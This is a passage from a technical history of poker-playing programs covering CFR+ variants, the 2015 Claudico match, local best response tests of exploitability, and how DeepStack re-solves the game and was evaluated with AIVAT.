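A second objection is that people can learn only so much from the strategy. A game can have many equilibria, and Bowling and colleagues warn that others may play differently. Cepheus shows that a dealer can play almost perfectly without limping, but it doesn't prove that limping is a mistake. The strategy is also less reliable in situations that a good opponent would never bring about. CFR+ weights each regret by how likely the opponent is to reach the situation, so it does little to improve play in situations the opponent almost never reaches. Cepheus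 still can't lose much there, but it may win less than it could from the opponent's mistake.

Finally, solving a game in Allis's sense guarantees only the value of the game, and Cepheus isn't designed to win as much as possible from weak players. It never adapts, and the lowest fifth of its visitors lost 225 mbb/g, far less than the 750 mbb/g they would have lost by folding every hand. A counter-strategy like the one Alberta's researchers had built from recorded hands would probably have won more from these visitors, but a good player could have exploited it.

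### Faster variants

Researchers have since found several ways to improve on CFR+. Brown and Sandholm showed in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very large mistakes. Suppose a player can choose between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000 chips. The first strategy picks each action a third of the time and loses an average of 333 chips. The two reasonable actions get regrets of 333 and 334, so the next strategy chooses between them almost evenly. Their total regrets then move apart by only one chip per iteration, and CFR+ needs about 470 iterations to stop choosing the 0-chip action.

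Giving early iterations less weight reduces the damage they do. Linear CFR weights the regret from iteration *t* by *t*, and with it the same player needs only about 30 iterations. Discounted CFR generalizes this approach. After each iteration *t*, it multiplies positive accumulated regrets by *t*^α / (*t*^α + 1) and negative ones by *t*^β / (*t*^β + 1). Setting β = 0 halves negative regrets after every iteration, a compromise between CFR, which keeps them, and CFR+, which resets them to zero. One of Brown and Sandholm's variants beat CFR+ in every game they tested.

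Predictive CFR+, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, predicts the next iteration's regrets before choosing a strategy. It usually uses the last iteration's regrets as the prediction. In the earlier example with A and B, A's total after one good iteration is 1 and its predicted next regret is also 1, so the algorithm plays A in proportion to 2 instead of 1, or a third of the time instead of a fifth. It then discards the prediction and stores only the actual regret.

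Later variants combine prediction with discounting. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate two of the newer variants in games too large for a table of regrets. Their programs learned faster in standard test games than other neural methods that also learn only from sampled play, and did better in matches in a large poker game.

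In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design a new CFR variant. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions that score best are more likely to be rewritten again. They started it from CFR+ and let it change how the algorithm stores regrets, chooses its strategy and computes the average strategy. Each version was scored by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations in four small games, including Leduc hold'em and a three-player version of Kuhn's game.

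The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, was less exploitable than every human-designed variant in 15 of 18 test games. It was also complicated, so the researchers removed parts of it one at a time to see which ones mattered. Three did:

- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.
- It forgets negative regrets quickly, cutting them by between a half and two thirds in every iteration.
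- It predicts the next regrets, then raises the totals to the power of 1.5, which favours the best actions more strongly.

A simpler algorithm with only these parts, WOP-CFR, came first in 14 of the 18 games. Its exploitability was typically about six times that of VAD-CFR on the four games used in the search, but about a quarter lower on the other 14. Much of what the language model had added was therefore overfitted to those four games, just as CFR strategies had overfitted to their abstractions.

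It is unclear how far these results extend to a game like limit hold'em. The test games had fewer than 350,000 information sets, while Cepheus's game had about 40 million times as many. The 500-iteration delay is half the length of the 1,000-iteration test, so it may suit that test better than longer or shorter runs. Li and colleagues ran the search only once and have no proof that the new algorithms converge.

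Researchers still don't fully understand CFR+. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) examines one of its four changes to CFR, updating one player and then the other. Alternation routinely makes the algorithm ten to a hundred times faster. A common explanation is that it works like prediction, because the second player responds to the strategy the first has just produced.

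Li and Huang tested this explanation by giving a predictive version the same fresh information but letting it use that information only once, instead of adding it to the stored regrets. If the explanation were right, the two versions should have performed about equally, but the predictive version ended 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium across a family of two-by-two games. Standard versions of three other explanations also failed in their tests on 47 matrix games and three small card and dice games.

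Other recent work speeds up the calculations without changing the algorithm. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR and its variants as matrix operations for graphics processors. Their program ran up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version in OpenSpiel, a widely used research library. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, since *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports that the fastest earlier system for graphics processors was still slower than a well-optimised solver on an ordinary processor. *GPU-CFR* itself claims an 80-fold speed-up. The solver in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reached about one seventh of the exploitability of PokerRL, an efficient open-source program, in the same time on a river situation with 93 game-tree nodes.

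Kim and Sandholm say their method could be added to Cepheus's division into subgames. But they point out that it doesn't necessarily make larger games solvable, because running faster doesn't reduce the memory needed to store a table of regrets.

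## No-limit programs before 2017 and the Claudico match

Researchers could not solve no-limit hold'em the way they had solved limit, because no computer can store regrets for 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The strongest no-limit programs therefore still relied on abstraction and had to simplify the betting as well as the cards. In 2015 one of them, Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico, played four of the best professionals and finished behind. The following year, a new test showed that other such programs could lose several times more per hand than a player who always folds.

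### A few bet sizes

According to Lisý and Bowling, the most successful programs in the competition all used CFR on an abstraction that grouped hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot.

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, the winner of the 2014 no-limit competition. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how Sam Ganzfried, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it. They chose the bet sizes manually, from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all the player's chips. They didn't group hands before the flop. For the later rounds, an algorithm grouped the possible flops, then grouped private hands separately within each group of flops. This let them divide the work among 961 processor cores, which ran CFR for several months.

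Claudico didn't follow the resulting strategy exactly. It rounded small probabilities down to zero, more aggressively in later rounds, where CFR had drawn fewer samples and its results were less reliable. On the river, it used an endgame solver instead of the stored strategy. The solver estimated which hands each player was likely to hold, grouped them by their chance of winning, and solved the last round as a linear program while the opponent waited. It assumed both players had followed the stored strategy up to that point, so it couldn't guarantee an equilibrium.

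### Translating an unlisted bet

Programmers call it translation when a program treats an unlisted bet as one of the sizes in its abstraction. Suppose the opponent bets *x* times the pot, and the nearest listed sizes are *A* below and *B* above. Claudico treated the bet as *A* with probability

*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)]

and as *B* otherwise. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so *x* = 0.2. The nearest listed options are a check (*A* = 0) and a bet of a quarter of the pot (*B* = 0.25). The formula gives (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6, so the program treats the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the rest of the time.

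The formula comes from simplified poker games in which the right response is known. A player who bluffs with *x* times the pot wins one pot if the opponent folds and loses *x* pots if the opponent calls. To make bluffing break even, the opponent should call with probability 1/(1 + *x*), which is 83.3% for a bet of 0.2 pots. The right calling rates for the two listed options are 100% and 80%. Mixing them one to five gives 83.3%, so the random translation produces the right calling rate.

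Even a good translation leaves the program with the wrong pot size. Suppose the listed sizes are half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bets three quarters of a 500-chip pot on the flop. The program treats this as a half-pot bet with probability 3/7. If it then calls, the real pot is 1,250 chips, but its stored strategy is for a pot of 1,000. If the same thing happens on the turn, the players reach the river with 3,125 chips in the pot, while the strategy is for a pot of 2,000. The program treats both bets as half-pot bets about 18% of the time.

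Ganzfried calls this the off-tree problem, because the real betting has left the tree of sequences that the program solved. Some of Alberta's programs made bets just to bring the real pot back in line with the assumed one. Claudico's endgame solver used the correct pot size, but only on the river. Later programs computed new strategies for the actual bet. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) avoids translation by training a neural network that tries many bet sizes. Its program won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, a margin too small to show which program was stronger.

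### The match at Rivers Casino

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, Claudico played four specialists in heads-up no-limit at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. Several players ranked Polk first in the world. Each of the four played 20,000 hands with the competition's blinds and 20,000-chip stacks.

For the duplicate format, the organisers paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and split each pair between two rooms. The chips had no cash value, but the players shared a $100,000 prize pool. Each player received $10,000, and the top three split the remaining $60,000 according to how far they finished ahead of last place. On the final scores, this formula gives Li about $44,700.

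| Player | Chips won | Result (mbb/g) | Result of the pair (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | +265 | +150 |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | +35 | +150 |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | +107 | +33 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −40 | +33 |
| All four | 732,713 | +92 | |

The players won 91.6 mbb/g overall. Ganzfried reports that the win was statistically significant at the 90% confidence level but not at 95%. If he used the usual two-sided test, the 95% margin of error was between about 92 and 109 mbb/g.

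### The "statistical tie"

*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the announcement by Carnegie Mellon and the casino, called the match a "statistical tie". Sandholm said even a tie with such players was a tremendous achievement. The organisers had said before the match that they would declare a draw if the difference was not statistically meaningful.

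Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reported the Claudico match as a clear human victory. Ganzfried, who had helped to build Claudico, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes the result as "on the very edge of the statistical test".

Calling the result a tie is misleading, because failing a 95% significance test doesn't show that the two sides were equally good. The best estimate of the humans' advantage is 92 mbb/g, almost twice what a professional aims to win, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to nearly 200 mbb/g. If the two sides had been equal, a lead this large for either side would have occurred less than one time in ten.

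Brown and Sandholm (2015) made the more modest claim that Claudico was the first program to compete with the very best humans at no-limit. Other matches give this some support. Kim had beaten Nick Frame, another specialist, by 139 mbb/g, and Polk had beaten Ben Sulsky by 247 mbb/g. But those matches lasted only 15,000 hands each, so luck could have moved either result by about 200 mbb/g.

### What went wrong

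Polk told Ganzfried that the misjudged pots were Claudico's biggest weakness. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop with about half its stack already in the pot. Translation had shrunk an earlier raise, so Claudico used a stored strategy for a hand in which it had put in around 7,000 chips, when the real number was close to 10,000. Calling would have put its last 10,000 chips at risk to win 30,000, which is profitable if the chance of winning is above 25%. With the wrong numbers, the call would have risked 13,000 to win 27,000 and needed a chance above 32.5%. Claudico's hand had about a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines, so the error turned an easy call into a close decision.

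In another hand, the human raised by slightly less than the smallest listed size. Claudico had only a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, but it did. It later folded a pair with a flush draw after putting in three quarters of its stack. Ganzfried and Polk reviewed the records of both hands together and agreed that the plays would have been reasonable if the pot had been as small as it was assumed to be in the strategy. Such errors were rare, but Ganzfried warned that they could add up against people looking for them.

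The players also objected to some of Claudico's bluffs. Once, with three spades among the public cards and no spade in its own hand, it bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700. Large bluffs can be correct, but this one is better with a spade in hand, because the opponent is then less likely to have a strong flush and call. The endgame solver did not distinguish between these cases because it grouped hands by their chance of winning, which put two equally weak hands in the same group even if only one contained a spade.

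Claudico's developers also noticed this problem and removed the largest bets from the endgame solver partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets. Their analysis also suggested it had profited from limping, which it did with almost 10% of its hands. (*Claudico* is Latin for "I limp".) Polk thought the river, where the endgame solver took over, was the strongest part of its game. Overall, he considered it a good player but not a top one.

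### How local best response works

Ganzfried's team had previously tested its programs only against other programs, which mostly followed fixed strategies computed in similar ways. The local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling introduced in 2016, is a much harsher opponent. It knows the complete strategy of the program under test, though not its cards, and plays each hand as follows:

1. Give equal probability to each of the 1,225 hands the program could hold, leaving out LBR's own two cards.
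2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of every hand by the chance that the program would take that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
3. Go through all the public cards still to come to find *w*, LBR's chance of winning at the end of the hand.
4. Value a call at *w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × cost of calling.
5. For each possible bet or raise, use the program's strategy to find the probability *f* that it folds. Work out LBR's new chance of winning, *w*′, against the hands that don't fold. The value is *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (pot + raise) − (1 − *w*′) × (cost of calling + raise)].
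6. Choose the option with the highest value, or fold if none is above zero.

The two formulas assume that nobody bets again after LBR's action. LBR repeats the whole calculation at its next turn.

For example, suppose the program is equally likely to hold a strong, a medium or a weak hand, and it bets 50 chips into a pot of 100 on the river. It makes this bet with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has a strong hand, given this bet, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 60%. If LBR can beat only the medium and weak hands, calling gains an average of 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 30 chips.

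Now suppose LBR could instead raise by another 150 chips, and the program would respond by folding all its medium and weak hands and half its strong ones, which is 70% of the time. LBR would lose whenever the program called. The raise has an expected value of 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 200 = 45 chips, so LBR bluffs.

LBR's expected winnings are a lower bound on a program's exploitability because LBR is a poker strategy, so it can't win more on average than a best response. Its measured winnings can still be too high by luck.

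The bound can be far too low. Against a player who always calls, the best plan is to wait for all five public cards and then go all in with the better half of hands, which wins about 50,000 mbb/g with stacks of 200 big blinds. LBR goes all in as soon as it is the favourite, and in Lisý and Bowling's test it won only 34,000. When they made it check or call for the first two rounds, it won 49,000.

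### Results against the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested two of Alberta's Hyperborean programs and two of the top three from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. The other, Baby Tartanian8, was left out because its developers couldn't take part in time. The winning margin in each match between the 2016 top three was under 24 mbb/g. The table shows how much each program lost to LBR in mbb/g, with margins of error of up to 152. At most, LBR could choose from 55 bet sizes, starting at a twentieth of the pot, plus betting everything. In the columns marked "late", it only checked or called before the turn.

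| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-size or all-in bets, late | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| No card grouping | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in the last column, over four times the 750 mbb/g they would lose by folding every hand. Head-to-head results did not show how exploitable the programs were. Moravčík and colleagues point out that Slumbot and Act1 were within 20 mbb/g of each other in direct play, although Act1 was 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable by LBR. They therefore used LBR to evaluate DeepStack too.

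LBR's results also depend heavily on its settings. Against Hyperborean 2013, waiting until the turn to bet raised its winnings from 619 to 5,062, because early bets made Hyperborean fold before it had put much money in. Giving LBR more bet sizes didn't always help, and it won less from Slumbot with 56 than with two.

### Cards or bets?

Lisý and Bowling attributed most of these losses to the grouping of hands. Almost every program's abstraction included pot-size and all-in bets, so the programs rarely had to translate bets when LBR used only those sizes. They still lost between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/g. The researchers also knew exactly which bets the Hyperborean programs' abstractions included. Using only those bets, LBR won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version, about 94% of what it won with all 56. Against the 2014 version, LBR won no more when it also used bets outside the abstraction.

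The last program in the table distinguished every hand instead of grouping cards, but its abstraction allowed only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in, with stacks half as deep. LBR lost 536 mbb/g when limited to the same four options. An exact best response with those options won only 90 mbb/g, so the program was close to equilibrium in that restricted game.

Its weakness was the bet sizes it had left out. With 56 sizes available, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g from a version that always translated a given bet to the same listed size. Translating bets randomly, as Claudico did, reduced this to 1,981 ± 224. With only a minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in, LBR still won 1,849 from the first version.

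The Hyperborean programs had used more of their memory to represent different bets and less to represent different hands, while the last program did the opposite. Each did badly in the area where it had used less memory, so these results don't mean that bet sizes matter little in general. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to equilibrium in the full game would probably take a fundamentally different approach.

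### Later tests on Slumbot

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes how Slumbot became a common benchmark, especially after its creator, Eric Jackson, put it online in 2021 for other programs to play. Researchers have also used more general methods to look for its worst-case performance.

Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network against a copy of Slumbot with a fixed strategy. Their method combines the network with a search through possible continuations, and draws Slumbot's hidden cards with the correct probabilities given its earlier actions. They did not program it to wait for the later rounds or to assume that the betting would stop. Using only pot-size and all-in bets, it won 1,259 mbb/g, compared with 763 for LBR when it used 56 bet sizes from the start and 4,020 when it waited until the later rounds to bet.

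*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) describes a different method, which looks a limited number of actions ahead and holds Slumbot's known strategy fixed for those actions. It estimates the value of the rest of the hand as if both sides played perfectly, and repeats the calculation as the hand goes on. The method won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g against Slumbot, while LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mbb/g against the same version.

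These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2016. Both later teams used a reconstruction that Jackson had helped to prepare, and he confirmed that its strategy differed from the one Lisý and Bowling tested. Waiting until the turn no longer helped LBR against the reconstruction. The lower numbers therefore don't show that the original was less exploitable than the 2016 results indicated. Even the lowest of the three figures is well above what a player would lose by folding every hand.

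### Strong play with a weak worst case

As with the limit programs, opponents who didn't know the complete strategy could not exploit most of these weaknesses. A human opponent sees the program's cards only when a hand reaches a showdown, and rarely meets exactly the same betting and public cards twice. Other programs were even less likely to find the errors, because most followed a fixed strategy and didn't look for any.

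A strong opponent without this knowledge wins much less. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a program by the poker training company GTO Wizard beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. That is a large margin, but only about a ninth of what the depth-limited method won from the reconstructed version.

The professionals who played Claudico had more chance to learn than most opponents. They had watched Tartanian7 beforehand, played for two weeks and analysed the hands together. They found Claudico's problem with unlisted bets but still won only 92 mbb/g. Nobody published an LBR result for Claudico, so it is unclear how much more they could have won.

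## How DeepStack re-solves the game as it plays

Claudico misjudged pots because it looked up its play in a strategy computed months earlier. DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, has no stored strategy for the whole game. Each time it acts, it computes a new strategy for the current pot, the public cards and the next few actions. Chess programs have always searched ahead in this way, but according to Moravčík and colleagues, nobody before them had a theoretically sound way to do so in a game with hidden cards.

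### Why the current situation is not enough

A chess player can find the best move from the board alone. In poker, the best play also depends on what the opponent could have won by playing differently earlier in the hand, and on both players' ranges. A player's range is the probability of each hand they could hold, given the betting so far.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. The first player tosses a coin, looks at it in secret, and then either sells it or plays on. Selling the coin earns 50 cents if it landed heads and costs 50 cents if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, winning a dollar from the first player if right and losing a dollar to the first player if wrong.

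The second player does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. The table shows the first player's average result in dollars.

| Coin | Sell | Play on, opponent guesses heads 25% of the time | Play on, opponent always guesses heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | +0.50 | −1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | −0.50 | +1 |

If the second player guesses heads 25% of the time, the first player gains nothing by playing on and breaks even overall. If the two selling prices swap, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part of the game hasn't changed.

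Even knowing the opponent's range would not solve the problem. In one equilibrium of this game, the first player plays on half the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. When the second player guesses, heads and tails are then equally likely, so both guesses seem equally good, and a program that solved only this part of the game might always guess heads. The first player could then sell every head and play on with every tail, averaging 75 cents. Claudico's endgame solver could make the same kind of mistake because it treated the opponent's range as fixed.

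### Re-solving from the opponent's values

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, worked out that a program also has to remember the opponent's counterfactual values. These are the opponent's average winnings with each possible hand if they bring that hand into the situation. In the coin game, the values are +0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails.

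Suppose the second player has solved the coin game, then forgotten the strategy and kept only those two numbers. If they guess heads with probability *q*, playing on earns the first player 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. Keeping the first result at or below 0.50 requires *q* ≥ 1/4, and keeping the second at or below −0.50 requires *q* ≤ 1/4, so the two numbers are enough to recover the strategy, *q* = 1/4.

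The same condition makes re-solving safe in larger games. If no opposing hand can earn more against the new strategy than it could against the old one, the exploitability of the whole strategy doesn't rise. To find such a strategy, the program solves a modified game in which the opponent, after seeing their hand, can either stop and take that hand's stored value or play on. The opponent can get the stored value by stopping, and the program can prevent them from getting more by playing the old strategy, so an equilibrium of the modified game can't give them more than that value.

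### A new strategy at every decision

Ordinary re-solving still needs an old strategy to start from. DeepStack avoids this by keeping just two lists during a hand, its own range and the opponent's values. At the start, all its hands are equally likely, and its solver estimates what each starting hand is worth to the opponent. It then follows three rules:

- After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's new values from the strategy it has just computed.
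- After a new public card, it removes hands that contain that card and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last computation.
- After the opponent's action, it leaves both lists unchanged.

The last rule works because the stored values already assume that the opponent chooses the best available action. If DeepStack can keep every opposing hand from earning more than its stored value after a bet, the opponent has gained nothing by choosing that bet. DeepStack therefore doesn't need to translate an unlisted bet, and it always starts from the real pot. An unlisted bet could still be worth more to the opponent than any listed one. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, consider this a small risk in practice if the search includes a few good bet sizes.

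DeepStack solves the modified game with a mixture of CFR and CFR+, picks an action at random according to the resulting probabilities, and then discards the strategy. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a later program for several games, describes it as an analogue of the search that programs use in games without hidden information.

### Where the search stops

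Solving the rest of the game at the first decision would involve more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Looking only about four actions ahead reduces this to at most 10¹⁷. DeepStack also limits the actions it considers to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which leaves about 10⁷ decision points. A single consumer graphics card could solve a game of that size in under five seconds. DeepStack averaged 3 seconds per action in its match against professionals, who averaged 15.

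Before the flop and on the flop, the search runs to the end of the betting round. On the turn and river, it runs to the end of the hand, though on the turn it groups similar hands for the river betting.

When DeepStack stops searching, it uses neural networks to get a value for every hand that either player could hold, whereas a chess program needs only one number for the position. These values depend on both players' ranges, which change with every iteration of CFR, so DeepStack needs new values hundreds of times for a single decision.

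### Training the networks

DeepStack has one network for the start of the flop betting and another for the start of the turn betting. Each takes the pot size and both players' ranges as input, with the possible hands sorted into 1,000 buckets. The network returns the value of each hand to each player as a fraction of the pot. A final step adjusts the values so that one player's expected winnings equal the other's losses.

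The training data came from randomly generated situations rather than human games. For each range, the researchers split the possible hands into a stronger and a weaker half and divided the probability between the halves at random. They repeated this within each half until every hand had a probability. They wanted unusual ranges because CFR passes through many of them before it reaches a sensible strategy.

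To train the turn network, DeepStack's developers solved 10 million situations on the turn, allowing only pot-size and all-in bets. This took more than 175 years of processor time on a cluster with 6,144 cores. For the flop network, they solved 1 million situations with DeepStack's own limited search, using the trained turn network to estimate values where the search stopped. To speed up play before the flop, they trained a third network on 10 million situations to predict the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops.

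The flop network's average prediction error, as a fraction of the pot, was 0.008 on its training situations and 0.034 on new ones. The turn network's errors were 0.016 and 0.026. The gap was probably larger for the flop network because its training set was much smaller.

### The bound on exploitability

Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability is less than

*k*₁ · ε + *k*₂ / √*T*

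where ε is the limit on the error in the network's values, *T* is the number of CFR iterations, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better networks and longer calculations therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired. The full version of the bound also grows with the number of times the program re-solves during a hand, because each new calculation adds some error.

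The version of DeepStack that played the professionals doesn't have this guarantee. It searched with only a few bet sizes, which the proof doesn't allow for. It also carried forward the opponent's values from its own calculations, although the proof requires the values a best response would earn. The researchers had no theoretical justification for this shortcut, but it generally worked better in small games. Even without these departures, the bound would be too loose in a game this large to guarantee anything, as CFR's general bound is in limit hold'em.

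*Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions could make such a program highly exploitable and names the way the networks encode ranges as one possible cause. The theory shows that the approach is sound in principle, but measuring DeepStack's strength required testing.

### How AIVAT removes luck

To measure that strength with few hands, Alberta's researchers developed AIVAT. It builds on the two corrections that Johanson used for the Polaris matches and adds one for the program's own random choices. For every card and every action by the program, it adds a correction to the result of the hand:

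average estimated value before the choice − estimated value after it

Suppose 9 of the 44 remaining cards would complete DeepStack's flush. Its expected result is an estimated +20 big blinds if the flush comes and −5 if it doesn't. The average over all 44 cards is (9 × 20 − 35 × 5) / 44 ≈ 0.1. If the flush comes and DeepStack wins 22 big blinds, the correction is 0.1 − 20 = −19.9, so the hand counts as a win of 2.1 big blinds.

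The same calculation works for a bluff, because the researchers know how often DeepStack would have made it. Suppose it bluffs a quarter of the time and otherwise checks, and against the opponent's actual cards a bluff is worth −6 big blinds and a check −2. The weighted average is −3, so when DeepStack bluffs, AIVAT adds 3 big blinds to its result. AIVAT also averages over all the private hands DeepStack could have played the same way. It can't correct for the opponent's random choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

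These corrections don't favour either side, because each one averages to zero over everything that could have happened, even if the estimated values are wrong. Poor estimates only remove less of the luck. In Leduc hold'em, where Burch and colleagues had almost perfect estimates, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when an equilibrium strategy played itself, and by 75% when the opponent called or raised at random. In no-limit hold'em, with estimates from a very coarse abstraction, it still reduced the standard deviation by 68%, enough to reach the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

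Researchers have to choose their estimates before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the published hands of a later six-player match. By fitting the estimates to the data, they made all 14 participants appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible when one player's winnings are another's losses. They also found that giving less weight to uncertain estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, at the risk of some bias. DeepStack's estimates came from its own networks, which the researchers had trained before DeepStack's match. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation in that match by 85%.

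### The match against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the players through its member organisations. Anyone who described themselves as a professional could take part, and 33 people from 17 countries did. The researchers asked each player to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Players could play up to four hands at once. The three with the best AIVAT results among those who finished received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

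Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The 33 players together played 44,852 hands. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips and 486 ± 40 after the AIVAT correction. Reaching the smaller margin of error from chips alone would have taken about 30 times as many hands, or almost 1.4 million.

The table shows DeepStack's winnings in mbb/g against the players who finished.

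| Player | After AIVAT | In chips |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | 70 ± 119 | −515 ± 575 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | 126 ± 103 | −65 ± 648 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 139 ± 97 | 174 ± 667 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 170 ± 99 | 153 ± 633 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 207 ± 87 | 160 ± 576 |
| Phil Laak | 212 ± 143 | 774 ± 677 |
| Kaishi Sun | 363 ± 116 | 5 ± 729 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | 411 ± 138 | −87 ± 753 |
| Antonio Parlavecchio | 618 ± 212 | 1,096 ± 962 |
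| Pol Dmit (finished late) | 1,008 ± 156 | 883 ± 793 |
| Muskan Sethi | 1,009 ± 184 | 2,144 ± 1,019 |

Three of the 11 players finished ahead in chips, but all 11 are estimated to have lost when their results are adjusted with AIVAT, and only Sturc's loss is too small to be statistically significant. DeepStack beat the 11 by an average of 394 mbb/g. Laak and Eslami had narrowly beaten Polaris at limit hold'em in 2007, but Laak lost clearly to DeepStack.

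### The local best response test

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, which had won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each of the competition programs. Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings, by between 383 ± 219 and 775 ± 255 mbb/g. In one setting, it could choose from 56 bet sizes on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its networks, and it lost 602 ± 214 mbb/g.

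The test shows that DeepStack didn't share the weaknesses of the earlier programs, but a lower bound of zero doesn't show that its exploitability was low. None of the four settings allowed local best response to bet before the flop, so the test would have missed any errors that only a pre-flop bet could exploit.

### How good were the opponents?

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the opponents of Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that played its own match in January 2017, as "top human specialist professionals". DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professionals and didn't have to specialise in the two-player game. Financial Advisor's *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros Achieving a Major AI Milestone* reports that Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, agreed that Libratus had faced better players but questioned whether people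 play their best after almost a month of continuous poker. DeepStack won by three times as much as Libratus, but its opponents were weaker, so the larger margin doesn't show that it was the stronger program.

The results suggest that many of DeepStack's opponents played badly. The 22 who dropped out lost an average of about 740 mbb/g, almost as much as if they had folded every hand. Four players each lost over 1,000 mbb/g across more than 1,500 hands. Zarick and colleagues, who studied the published hands, found that many of the players played strategies far from those that professionals consider sound and that poker programs use.

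The prizes gave most of them little reason to try harder, because a player who was well behind had almost no chance of winning one. At the match's average pace, 3,000 hands took about 31 hours of thinking time, or less for someone playing several hands at once. By contrast, the four professionals who played Claudico had each received at least $10,000.

The match is still good evidence that DeepStack could beat competent professionals. The six finishers with the best results lost an average of about 150 mbb/g, three times what a professional aims to win, and choosing them by their results probably understates DeepStack's advantage. But we can't tell from the match, or from its overall margin of 486 mbb/g, how DeepStack would have done against the best heads-up specialists.

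### The reimplementation and Slumbot

DeepStack's creators published no results against earlier programs either. Their direct rivals, Sandholm and Brown (2017), said in *Science AMA Series*, a public question session about Libratus, that the DeepStack team had refused a match against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. They concluded that there was no sign that DeepStack was even the second-best program.

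In 2020, Zarick and colleagues, who included Brown, tried to fill it by rebuilding DeepStack from its published description. Their networks had smaller errors than the originals on the flop and turn, and their version chose each opening action about as often as DeepStack had. Local best response lost 536 mbb/g to it. Yet over 150,000 hands it lost 63 mbb/g to Slumbot, which doesn't search and had lost thousands of mbb/g to local best response. The 95% margin of error is about 78 mbb/g, so the two may have been equally strong. The rebuilt program also differed from the original on the turn, where it searched only as far as the river and used a new network for the rest, because Moravčík and colleagues hadn't described how the original grouped hands there.

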